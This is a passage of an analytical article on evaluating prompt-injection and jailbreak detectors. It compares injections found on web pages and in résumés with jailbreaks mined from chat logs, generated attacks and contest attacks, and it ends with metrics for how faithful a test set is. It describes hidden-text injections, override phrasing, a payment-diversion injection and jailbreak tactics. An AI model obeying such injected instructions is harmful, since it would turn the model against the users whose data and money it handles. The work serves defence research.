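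Pendlebury and colleagues concluded that a fair test needs training samples that predate the test samples, benign and malicious samples from the same periods, and a realistic share of malware in the test set. If the malware is older than the benign apps, a classifier can separate the two by age, for example by checking for Android functions introduced after the malware appeared. In their test with mismatched periods, DREBIN scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their results in the realistic setting. A prompt collection that pairs recent jailbreaks with old chat logs could create the same shortcut, because the two would mention different events and products.

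Such mistakes are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers published at leading security conferences over ten years and found widespread pitfalls in design, implementation and evaluation. Its experiments showed that individual pitfalls can produce unrealistic results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) similarly reviews security research on language models and offers guidelines for avoiding the pitfalls. It lists the papers reviewed but, to protect reputations, reports the pitfalls only in aggregate, so readers cannot use it to check a particular detector's evaluation.

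### Do attackers use the methods that researchers test?

Researchers often attack a classifier by computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the classifier's score. Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and academia, could not identify a real attacker who had done this. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes their summary, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." This is limited evidence, because defenders may never notice an attack that evades detection, and if they do, they may not know how the attacker designed it.

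Network attackers also have practical reasons to prefer simple changes that require no knowledge of the detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot normally see inside a deployed intrusion detector, and that operators do not set these systems up for outsiders to query. The features of network traffic depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change them freely.

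These obstacles are weaker for attacks on language models. Anyone can send repeated messages to a public chatbot and see which ones it blocks. An attacker can also download a released detector such as PIGuard and compute its gradients. Attackers may still prefer methods that take less effort. If so, PromptShield loses little realism by leaving out attacks found by numerical optimisation. But evidence from network security is not enough to show whether they do, because attackers there had much less access.

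### Where the comparison with prompts breaks down

Pendlebury and colleagues used AndroZoo, a public archive of more than 8.5 million dated apps, most of them with verdicts from many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out the apps in between, which made up about 13% of the archive. This probably made their test easier than real use, where a classifier has to judge those apps too. They also excluded apps from after 2016, partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

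Companies rarely share the prompts that attackers send them, so developers of prompt detectors find it harder to run a time-ordered test. They also have less basis for choosing a realistic share of attacks. Pendlebury and colleagues could choose 10% malware because several sources put the share of malware among Android apps between 6% and 18.8%.

Attack families are also harder to define for prompts than for malware. Variants of a malicious app often share code, which analysts can use to trace their common origin, and an attacker who alters an app has to make sure it still runs. A prompt only has to be intelligible to the model, so an attacker can reword it in seconds, and two prompts that use the same trick may have no distinctive words in common.

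The drop that Pendlebury and colleagues measured therefore can't tell us how large the drop would be for prompts. It could be larger for prompts because they are easy to reword. It could also be smaller, because a detector built on a language model may recognise a reworded trick, whereas DREBIN and MaMaDroid relied on features of an app's code.

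## What attackers have been observed to send

For years, researchers who studied malicious prompts had little more than scattered reports of single attacks, while malware researchers had archives of dated samples. In 2026, several teams ran large-scale searches for injections in web pages and job applications. An older project had looked for jailbreaks in published chat logs. Each team's method limited the kinds of attack it could find.

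### Injections on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They took phrases typical of prompt injections, such as requests to disregard earlier instructions, from research papers and industry reports, and swapped in synonyms to make 3,963 search strings. To find more cases, they also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers.

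The strings matched 31,206 passages, and the team confirmed 15,387 of them as injections, meaning that the text instructed an AI system rather than just quoting or explaining such an instruction. Two reviewers divided the cases and cross-checked 200 from each share. About half of the confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page, where the team accepted every match. Headers are unlikely to contain text that quotes or explains an injection, so this rule probably caused few errors.

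In Common Crawl, 57% of the matches were benign text, such as documentation, code examples or news articles about prompt injection. A detector that reacts only to the phrases would flag all of them, so they would make good benign test samples, especially for a company whose users read about security.

The confirmed injections in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. This gives a rough estimate of the share of pages that contain attacks, which earlier calculations of precision had to assume. If a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate read pages from this archive at random, it would raise roughly 1,400 false alarms for every injection it caught. But agents don't read pages at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, although job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even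 among popular sites. An assistant that mostly reads popular pages might therefore encounter fewer injections than the archive suggests, and one that searches for jobs might encounter more.

Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, often to confuse or turn away the programs that collect text from their pages. Across all three sources, most injections were not attempts at theft. The table gives their apparent aims. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

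| Apparent aim | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
| Restrict the reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Extract secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 0.1% |

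Some of these cases are hard to label. A note telling AI systems to ignore their instructions and not to train on a page conflicts with a scraper's instructions, but the company that runs the scraper might want to respect it. A job site that hides an instruction in its application form to catch automated applicants is defending itself, even though the instruction amounts to an attack on the applicant's agent. Developers who collect injections from the web have to decide whether their detector should flag such text.

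Few of the injections work on current models. Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text without the page's markup. Rates were lower when the markup was included, perhaps because it shows which text is hidden, but some of those pages were also too long for the model to process. The test covered only summaries, so we can't infer from it how an agent with access to a bank account would behave.

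HTTP headers contained 51% of the injections, and a detector that scans only the text of a page would never receive them. Copying these injections into a plain-text dataset would put real attacks in a channel where attackers did not put them.

### What a search for known phrases can find

According to Khodayari and colleagues, 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's current task. This figure is weak evidence about attackers in general, because the team searched for phrases of that kind. An injection in Japanese, or one written as a product specification that never mentions instructions, would probably match none of the 3,963 strings. A site could also show its injection only to AI agents and send ordinary text to Common Crawl's crawler. The team calls its count a lower bound for these reasons.

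For Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for popular injection phrases, so they could find only injections that used those phrases. They used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks that change an assistant's tone, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote businesses, and efforts to keep AI agents away. One page tried to lure agents to a second page that never finishes loading. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine.

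Most of the malicious cases looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The researchers saw no significant use on the open web of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google measured a 32% relative rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a few dozen extra pages or several thousand. One operator adding the same hidden comment to every page of a large site might account for it. The rise is consistent with Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for AI agents, but eight pages per million is still very few.

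### Cases chosen by security companies

The security software company Forcepoint monitored live websites for four phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten of the pages Forcepoint found and treats them all as attacks. Several look more like jokes. One has an instruction to write a poem about corn instead of answering, another has one to repeat the word "cows" in any summary, and a third has its instruction under a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that this label is there to fool human reviewers, but a bored developer may have meant it literally. A fourth page includes a request for a secret key but also mentions a "flag", the usual word for the prize in a hacking game.

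The most serious example tells an agent to send $5,000 to a named payment account. Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions as signs that whoever wrote it expected an agent to follow them. But a joke could include the same details, and there is no evidence that any agent sent the money.

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes thirteen cases in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). The most elaborate is a page selling military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contains 24 injection attempts meant to make an AI ad-review system approve it. Some used invisible or off-screen text, some used encoded text that a script would decode after the page loaded, and others repeated the instruction in several languages. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-review system.

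The code on that page labels many of the attempts by technique, as if the author had worked through a list. Published research on evasion may therefore have reached at least one scammer. The 24 attempts share one author and one goal, so they belong on the same side of a train/test split.

Such elaborate disguises seem to be rare. In Unit 42's wider data, 85.2% of injections relied on what the team calls social engineering, such as claiming authority or presenting the instruction as a security update. Only 2.1% of injections used instructions in several languages.

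The mix of attacks also depends on where a team looks. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, but only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed contained destructive or similar commands. Text in plain view made up 37.8% of Unit 42's cases, while 87% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' larger study were invisible to a person reading the page. The two teams sorted their cases differently, and Unit 42 drew on its company's own monitoring and gave no total. It's therefore unclear which mix is closer to what an average agent encounters, and a benchmark could match one well but the other poorly.

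These reports also overlap. The site with the $5,000 demand appears in both companies' lists. Another of Sewani's examples, which tells an AI system to direct users to the page's own website, closely resembles a template that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on one host. If a developer trained a detector on one company's published cases and tested it on another's, some test attacks might be copies of the training attacks.

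None of the web searches could show how often attacks succeed, because the researchers could read the pages but couldn't see what happened inside other people's agents. Attackers with a method that works also have good reason to use it on only a few chosen targets and to avoid phrases that security companies search for. Public collections may therefore over-represent failed attempts.

### Hidden text in job applications

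In documents, researchers can also search for text that human readers wouldn't see, whatever it says. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company. The main detector flags text that is tiny, close to the background colour, or otherwise almost invisible on the page. A language model then classifies each passage as an attempt to manipulate the screening or an accident of formatting.

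The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which is doubtful. They ran a second, slower detector on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples of the results by hand. The main detector had flagged 793 of the 62,029, and the checks imply that about 683 of those flags were correct. The slower detector found another 41, for a total of about 724, slightly fewer than the main detector had flagged. The team also checked 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. But with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain something hidden, which is three times the rate the team was trying to measure. The true figure could therefore be above or below 1%.

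More than 90% of the flagged résumés held only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advert. About 140 résumés, roughly one in 1,400 of the whole collection, contained instructions for the screening system. Around 60% of those instructions combined several simple techniques, and about 28% were plain requests that were hidden but not otherwise disguised.

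A hidden list of skills gives a model no instructions, so it isn't prompt injection by the usual definition. The practice is also older than screening by language models. Between late 2019 and 2023, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in the longer-running of the two datasets already contained hidden content, probably to fool keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but did not test either explanation.

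Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a public account of the study, reports that at least 1% of résumés contain hidden instructions and calls the trend quickly accelerating. In the study itself, the share of résumés with hidden instructions was falling by 2025. The estimated number of manipulated résumés was still growing in the one dataset where the team could estimate it, because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

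Zhang and colleagues also tested three general injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were confirmed to contain hidden content. Meta's PromptGuard caught 5% of these, and PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether the text contains an injection, caught 7%. DataSentinel caught 87% but also flagged nearly all the benign résumés. The two low figures may understate how well those detectors find instructions. If the 100 cases had the same mix as the dataset they came from, only about ten contained an instruction, so a perfect detector of instructions would have caught only about 10% of the cases.

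The extracted text of a résumé may show no evidence of this kind of manipulation. "Python, Java, SQL" is an ordinary line in an engineer's résumé, and it is suspicious only when written in white text on a white page. If a developer saves such attacks as plain text, the dataset loses the feature that separates them from benign samples, and a detector trained on that dataset can't learn to use it.

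The study offers some evidence on whether attackers use numerical optimisation to write prompts, which the evidence from network security could not settle. Zhang and colleagues found none of the strange, meaningless text that this method usually produces. Their result is more informative than a similar one from a phrase search, because the first stage of their detector doesn't depend on wording. However, the language model in the second stage may have misclassified some gibberish as a formatting error. Applicants also have little opportunity to optimise their text, because they normally can't query the employer's system to see which version scores best. The result may therefore not apply to attacks on public chatbots.

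Like job applicants, academic authors have hidden text in documents. Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2025 academic authors used prompt injections to influence peer review, but describe reports of such incidents as largely anecdotal. These cases show that people attack AI reviewers of papers, but without a systematic count it is unclear how often.

### Jailbreaks in chat logs

A jailbreak isn't visible on a public page, so researchers need records of conversations. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions, used two published chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Nobody had asked the users in these logs to attack the chatbots.

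The researchers took single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as harmful. They gave each prompt to a model with only light safety training and kept the 16,854 that produced a harmful answer, reasoning that such a model would refuse a plain harmful request. They read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics, each a single device such as putting a content warning before the harmful material or presenting it as a joke. They then had GPT-4 search all the prompts for these tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters.

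That number suggests great variety, though some of it probably comes from the method. GPT-4 also found an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt in a sample from HH-RLHF, a safety-training dataset that the researchers considered not adversarial enough. GPT-4 may therefore have counted some ordinary features of writing as tactics. The logged prompts still averaged far more, at 6.3 tactics each.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* applies the same analysis to DAN, an older collection of jailbreak prompts named after the "do anything now" persona. DAN's 666 prompts had 510 clusters of tactics and an average of 6.6 tactics each, making them just as complex as the chat logs by number of tactics per prompt. The paper presents the logs as the richer source because they contain far more clusters, but they also supplied 25 times as many prompts, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more clusters.

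LMSYS-Chat-1M had 2,526 clusters and WildChat had 3,903, but the two logs combined had 5,688. If the clusters are comparable, only about 740 of them, or 13%, appeared in both logs. Very fine distinctions between tactics could explain part of this small overlap. Users of different chatbots may also try different things, in which case a detector trained on one product's log would have seen no examples of many tactics used on another.

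The filters removed some attacks that a detector would have to handle. They excluded jailbreaks that failed against the lightly trained model, although an attacker might use these on a different model where they work. They also excluded conversations in which a user gets the model to comply only after several messages, and attacks where the moderation software flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The logs come from chatbots whose conversations researchers later published, and anyone planning a serious crime has a reason to avoid those chatbots. All the prompts date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't reflect how attackers have adapted to newer models.

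The logged jailbreaks combine about six tactics on average, while most injections on web pages simply order the agent to do something else, sometimes with a claim of authority. One likely reason is that a chatbot user sees the refusal and can try another tactic, whereas someone who hides a sentence on a website usually never learns whether an agent read it. A detector trained on web injections would therefore be poorly prepared for attackers who can revise their prompts.

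### How reused templates affect test scores

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often the same attack recurs on the web. They replaced variable parts of each injection, such as numbers, with placeholders and grouped injections whose remaining words were similar. This grouping produced 363 templates from 15,387 injections. Of these templates, 54 accounted for 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once.

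A detector that recognised only the 54 common templates would have 95% recall if every injection counted equally, but 15% if every template did. The higher figure estimates the share of attacks it would stop if its traffic resembled the collection, while the lower one measures how much of the known variety it covers. Removing near-duplicates from a benchmark moves the same detector's score towards the lower figure.

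Counting websites gives yet another set of weights. The table shows four of the most common templates and the number of hosts (separate web servers) on which each appeared.

| What the template asks for | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 3,504 | 373 |
| A story about a given topic | 1,463 | 2 |
| Sending the user to a named site | 1,262 | 1 |
| Endless repetition of a fixed string | 1,023 | 1,018 |

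Requests for endless repetition make up 7% of injections but appear on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the study, or about half. Requests for a story make up 10% of injections but come from only two hosts, so a detector's score could change noticeably if one operator deleted them. Host counts are also biased. Only 285 hosts in Common Crawl had any injection, so most of the 1,018 must have come from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched directly for known phrases. Developers who report a frequency-weighted score should therefore say what they counted and check whether counting something else changes the score much.

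Reuse on this scale also makes a random split almost useless for testing whether a detector catches new templates. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the injections to training, the published counts imply that less than 2% of the test attacks would use a template absent from training. A detector could miss all of those and still have a recall above 98%.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of $v$, the share of incoming attacks that come from new families, if each template counts as a family. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next sample belongs to an unseen group by dividing the number of groups seen exactly once by the number of samples:

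$$\hat v=\frac{144}{15{,}387}\approx0.009.$$

New templates would then make up about 1% of injections, so a detector's recall on them would hardly affect its expected recall. That estimate is probably far too low for most detectors in use. The method assumes that samples are independent, but one site owner can publish a thousand copies of the same injection. It also estimates only what more searches of the same kind would find, and searches for known phrases tend to miss new templates. Attackers trying to avoid a detector have good reason to write new ones.

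Splitting the data by date only partly separates training attacks from test attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found Internet Archive copies from about a year earlier for 89% of their Common Crawl pages, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. If a developer trained on the pages from October 2024 and tested on those from October 2025, many test attacks would come from pages already in the training data. This split would still give a reasonable estimate of overall recall, because agents keep encountering old pages. To measure recall on new attacks, the developer should date each template by its first known appearance and test only on templates that appeared after the cutoff.

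Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. Only 13 of the injections tried to extract secrets or a system prompt, so a detector could miss all 13 and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of recall. A company whose agent can read customer records would care more about those 13 than about 3,504 requests for random numbers. It could report recall separately for each aim, but 13 examples would give a very imprecise estimate for data theft, so it would need to find or write more attacks of that kind.

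## Attacks made for testing, compared with observed attacks

Developers who have too few observed attacks can write their own or download a collection that researchers made for testing. Those researchers mostly wanted attacks that worked against a model, and few had a record of what attackers were sending. The difference between a collection and observed attacks depends partly on how the researchers made the collection.

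### How researchers make attacks

Many methods start from a list of undisguised harmful requests, such as AdvBench or HarmBench. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from HarmBench's standard set, which has 200 requests in seven subject categories. Whoever writes such a list chooses the imaginary attackers' goals, and every jailbreak built on it has those same goals.

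Researchers can then put each request into a template and vary the wording. GPTFuzzer, a program that works this way, turned human-written jailbreaks into 7,700 prompts, according to *AutoRed* (2025). *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, says most methods still rely on strategies that people supply. The resulting prompts often reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect, so a detector's high recall on them may partly reflect the repetition.

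Combining templates with requests quickly produces a very large dataset. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied 912 strategies to 125 harmful requests and got 114,000 prompts. A random split would put prompts that share a strategy or a request in both the training and test sets. A developer could instead hold out a fifth of the strategies and a fifth of the requests, but only 4% of the prompts, about 4,550, would combine a new strategy with a new request. Another 32% would have a new strategy or a new request, but not both, and the developer would have to keep those out of training too.

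Optimisation can produce attacks without a template. GCG, a common method, uses a model's gradients to search for text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. The result is often gibberish. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that successful GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, had an average perplexity of about 4,063, compared with about 9 for successful attacks written by language models. A simple filter for gibberish could catch most GCG attacks, so including many of them in a test could raise a detector's recall without showing how it handles fluent text.

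AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and combines them over many rounds, keeping the versions that work best. Its attacks are readable but almost identical, with an average similarity of 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same text. They broke Vicuna on 89% of the requests, but when the researchers required attacks to be clearly different, AutoDAN couldn't find a second one.

A language model can also act as the attacker. In PAIR, one model writes an attack, reads the target's response, and revises the attack until it succeeds or the attempts run out. This resembles what a persistent chatbot user does after a refusal, although the attacking model has its own patterns of phrasing.

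WildTeaming, the method in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, instead recombines tactics found in real users' chat logs. It takes a plain harmful request, picks several tactics at random, and has a language model rewrite the request using them. Two filters then discard prompts that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. Because WildTeaming picks tactics at random, how often a combination appears in the dataset doesn't show how often people use it.

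The developers used this method to build WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 prompts with responses. It contains plain harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. The last group is especially useful for training detectors because the same process produced both it and the jailbreaks, so a detector can't tell them apart just by recognising the generator's style.

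### Selection by success against a model

Researchers usually keep or favour the attacks that succeed, and success depends on the target. In the WildTeaming tests, GCG succeeded on 90% of requests against Vicuna but on 52% against Tulu 2, another small model. The comparison attacks in *AutoRed* included GCG prompts made with Vicuna and a set filtered for success against Claude 2. A detector trained on those prompts would be fitted to the weaknesses of models that few people still use.

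Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, show that an attack generator can adapt strongly to one target. They used 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from WildJailbreak. Pairing one request with two tactics gives more than 8 trillion combinations. For each attempt, a small neural network scored 500 random combinations and passed the most promising to a language model, which wrote the attack. The network then learned from the result.

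In 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, the most aggressive version of this system succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 8.8% for random recombination. The system is useful to the developer of Llama 3 because it concentrates on the model's weak points. But if someone turned the successful attacks into a general test set, those weak points would determine the set's mix of tactics. Attackers may also adapt to a target, but they can adapt again when the target changes, while a published dataset stays the same.

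Selecting the most successful attacks can also narrow the range of goals they cover. For *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues generated a pool of attacks against four small models and kept the prompts that worked against the most models. These prompts had an average success rate of 81.8% on other models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool. But they covered only 77.5% of the original requests, while the random selection covered 95%. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn raised coverage to 100% but lowered the success rate to 73.3%.

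Hossain and colleagues select prompts without checking whether they break a model. Their score favours prompts that keep much of the original request's meaning but that a classifier rates as only moderately harmful. Such a dataset could be unusually hard for detectors that resemble the classifier and easier for others.

Datasets of successful attacks also differ from observed attacks because many observed attacks fail, as Khodayari and colleagues found for injections on web pages. Leaving out failures makes a dataset less faithful to what attackers send, but it may better reflect the attacks that cause harm. Such a dataset might be acceptable to a company that wants to stop successful attacks, but a company that wants to predict how many alarms its detector will raise needs the failures too.

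In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, both in plain form and with known jailbreak techniques applied. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks, but it fell for three models, possibly because they refuse text that looks like a jailbreak. If so, a dataset that keeps only the attacks that succeed against one of these models would leave out recognisable jailbreaks, which attackers may still send.

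### Contests

In a contest, people write attacks for a prize or for fun. In the online game Gandalf, for example, players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. Contest entries can include ideas that a generator would not produce, but the organisers choose the goal and the target, and players usually face no penalty for a failed attempt.

In 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), he reports that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails and that nobody obtained the secret. Some senders pretended to be administrators or claimed a security emergency, and others wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. Fiu could reply but had instructions not to, so part of the challenge was to persuade it to reply.

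The emails reached the assistant through a real inbox, as an attacker's email would. But nearly all of them were attempts to get the same file, so a detector trained on them might learn to look for the file's name. None of them succeeded, and many are probably related, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The unusual volume of mail also helped trigger Google's fraud detection, and the assistant lost its email account for three days.

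The absence of leaks is weaker evidence of security than the number of emails suggests. If the 6,000 attempts were independent, zero leaks would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But Fiu at first read emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. After about 500 emails, it also wrote in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context. A real attacker's email would usually arrive among ordinary messages, without other attacks to alert the assistant.

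Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Irarrázaval suspects that a less capable model would have done worse. He also thinks that a long exchange would be more dangerous than the same number of separate emails. The contest's attacks were therefore more like an injection on a web page, whose author gets no reply, than a jailbreak in a chat.

Larger contests have the same difficulty with goals. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMail-Inject, a public competition against an email assistant that produced 208,095 unique attacks. Its four scenarios set the attackers' goals, so the attacks vary much more in wording than in goals. Another public competition, the source of the IPIArena benchmark, had 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and control of a computer. A developer could hold out whole scenarios from IPIArena, but holding out one of LLMail-Inject's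 four would remove much of the dataset's range.

Contest rules also affect which techniques people use. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51.0% of the dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario. The participants had too little time and too few resources for numerical optimisation. The mix of techniques in that dataset therefore partly reflects these limits, and attackers with more time and computing power might choose differently.

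Contest data can also misrepresent how skilled real attackers are. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most contest attacks may come from inexperienced players or people who submit the same thing repeatedly. If every submission counts equally, these attacks can obscure those of a few experts. Real attackers also include beginners, but probably not in the same proportion.

### How to measure fidelity

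Developers who have a sample of observed attacks can compare it with their test set. The simplest measure is coverage, the share of observed tactics that appear in the test set at least once. Developers can count every tactic equally or weight each by how often attackers use it. A test set with thousands of prompts can still have poor coverage if most of them use the same few tactics.

Chang and colleagues measured a related kind of coverage in nine prompt-injection benchmarks by classifying attacks on nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user and whether the attack aims to change the agent's memory. Most benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, complete in one piece, readable without decoding, free of conditions, and not meant to change the agent permanently. The nine properties allow 144 pairings of a value of one property with a value of another,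 and about 19 of these (13%) appeared in none of the benchmarks.

This measures coverage of what attackers could do, so low coverage doesn't by itself mean low fidelity. If nobody uses a pairing, a faithful dataset wouldn't contain it. The concentration on visible text is more worrying, because most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues and Unit 42 found on web pages were not in plain view.

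Coverage also doesn't measure how often each tactic is used. Suppose a test set and a sample of observed attacks contain the same four tactics, and a developer has measured the detector's recall on each one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tactic | Share of test set | Share of observed attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Disguised spelling | 30% | 5% | 0.90 |
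| Instructions hidden in documents | 10% | 60% | 0.50 |
| Fake messages from the operator | 10% | 15% | 0.70 |

Coverage is 100%, but the proportions are very different. The total variation distance puts a number on the difference. If $p_i$ is the share of tactic $i$ in the test set and $q_i$ is its share of observed attacks, then

$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no tactic in common. Here the differences are 0.30, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.05, which add up to 1.10, so the distance is half that, 0.55. For the shares to match, 55% of the test attacks would have to change tactic.

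The developer can then reweight recall. With the test set's shares, overall recall is

$$0.5(0.95)+0.3(0.90)+0.1(0.50)+0.1(0.70)=0.865.$$

With the observed shares, it is

$$0.2(0.95)+0.05(0.90)+0.6(0.50)+0.15(0.70)=0.64.$$

Once deployed, the detector would miss 36% of attacks, compared with 13.5% in the test. The developer only needed to learn which tactics attackers use to find this out, and didn't have to retrain the detector or collect more test attacks.

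The distance also limits how much overall recall can change. The change can't be larger than the distance multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest recall. Here that limit is $0.55\times0.45$, or about 0.25, and the actual drop is 0.225. If the detector had the same recall on every tactic, the proportions wouldn't affect overall recall. A large distance is therefore a reason to check recall by tactic, but it doesn't prove that the overall score is wrong.

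Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the test set has few examples of a common tactic. If this test set had 1,000 independent attacks, only 100 would be hidden instructions, but they would receive 60% of the weight. Reweighting would raise the standard error of overall recall from about 0.010 to 0.031. If a tactic were missing from the test set, the test could not measure recall on it. If that tactic made up 20% of observed attacks, overall recall could fall anywhere within a range of 20 percentage points.

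The method also assumes that recall on a tactic is the same for test attacks and observed attacks. This assumption could fail if, for example, the test set stores hidden instructions as plain text and attackers hide them in white type. A developer can look for differences within a tactic by training a classifier to tell test attacks from observed ones, then testing it on samples not used in training. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference.

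With equal numbers of test and observed attacks, the best possible classifier for this test has an accuracy of $(1+\text{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance. In the invented case, a classifier given only the tactic would label role-play and disguised spelling "test" and the other two tactics "observed", and it would be right 77.5% of the time. A classifier given the full text can do better if the sets also differ in wording or format.

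Anyone who finds high accuracy should check what the classifier relies on before rejecting the dataset. It may be something trivial, such as length or a missing line break, that has no effect on the detector. Fomin's classifier could usually identify the dataset a prompt came from, which shows how easy it can be to tell collections apart. Low accuracy can also mislead if the classifier is weak or has too few observed attacks to learn from.

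### Comparisons of generated, human and observed attacks

Direct comparisons of generated and observed attacks are hard to find, and the most useful ones come from studies with other aims. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, generated attacks were simpler than jailbreaks from chat logs, by GPT-4's rather generous count of the tactics in each prompt. The jailbreaks from chat logs averaged 6.3 tactics, compared with 4.6 for attacks generated by PAIR and 3.9 for those generated by PAP, a method that rewrites requests as attempts at persuasion.

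Recombining the mined tactics doesn't reproduce the original mix either. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the tactics and goals in several datasets, including WildJailbreak and a set of harmful requests from WildChat, one of WildJailbreak's two source logs. The table shows five of the ten tactics reported. One prompt can use several.

| Tactic | WildJailbreak | WildChat |
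|---|---|---|
| Softened description of the harm | 58% | 32% |
| Moral justification | 53% | 13% |
| Indirect or coded terms | 30% | 11% |
| Role-play | 23% | 17% |
| Request nested in another task | 18% | 2% |

All ten tactics were more common in WildJailbreak than in the WildChat sample, probably in part because the sample included plain harmful requests that weren't jailbreak attempts. But those requests don't easily explain why nested tasks were nine times as common in WildJailbreak and role-play only 1.4 times as common. The tactics overlap, so their shares don't add up to 100% and the total variation distance doesn't apply.

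The distance measure does apply to goals, which Wu and colleagues sorted into seven separate categories. Sexual content made up 55.0% of the WildChat requests and 3.7% of WildJailbreak, while discrimination made up 6.4% of the WildChat requests and 32.5% of WildJailbreak. The published shares give a distance of 0.60 between the two datasets. A second set of eight categories gives 0.57, so the gap doesn't depend much on the choice of categories.

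For four other datasets made to train or test models, the distance from WildChat in the seven categories ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. Wu and colleagues' own dataset was the closest, at 0.51. They had tried to spread it evenly over many goals, which reduced its distance from WildChat but did not make it a close match. An evenly spread dataset is varied, but it will be far from any log in which one goal dominates.

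WildChat represents the users of one chatbot, so not every test set needs to match it. A bank, for example, would have little reason to fill half its tests with requests for sexual stories. But its developers still need to know the mix of attacks in their own traffic before they can interpret a detector's overall recall.

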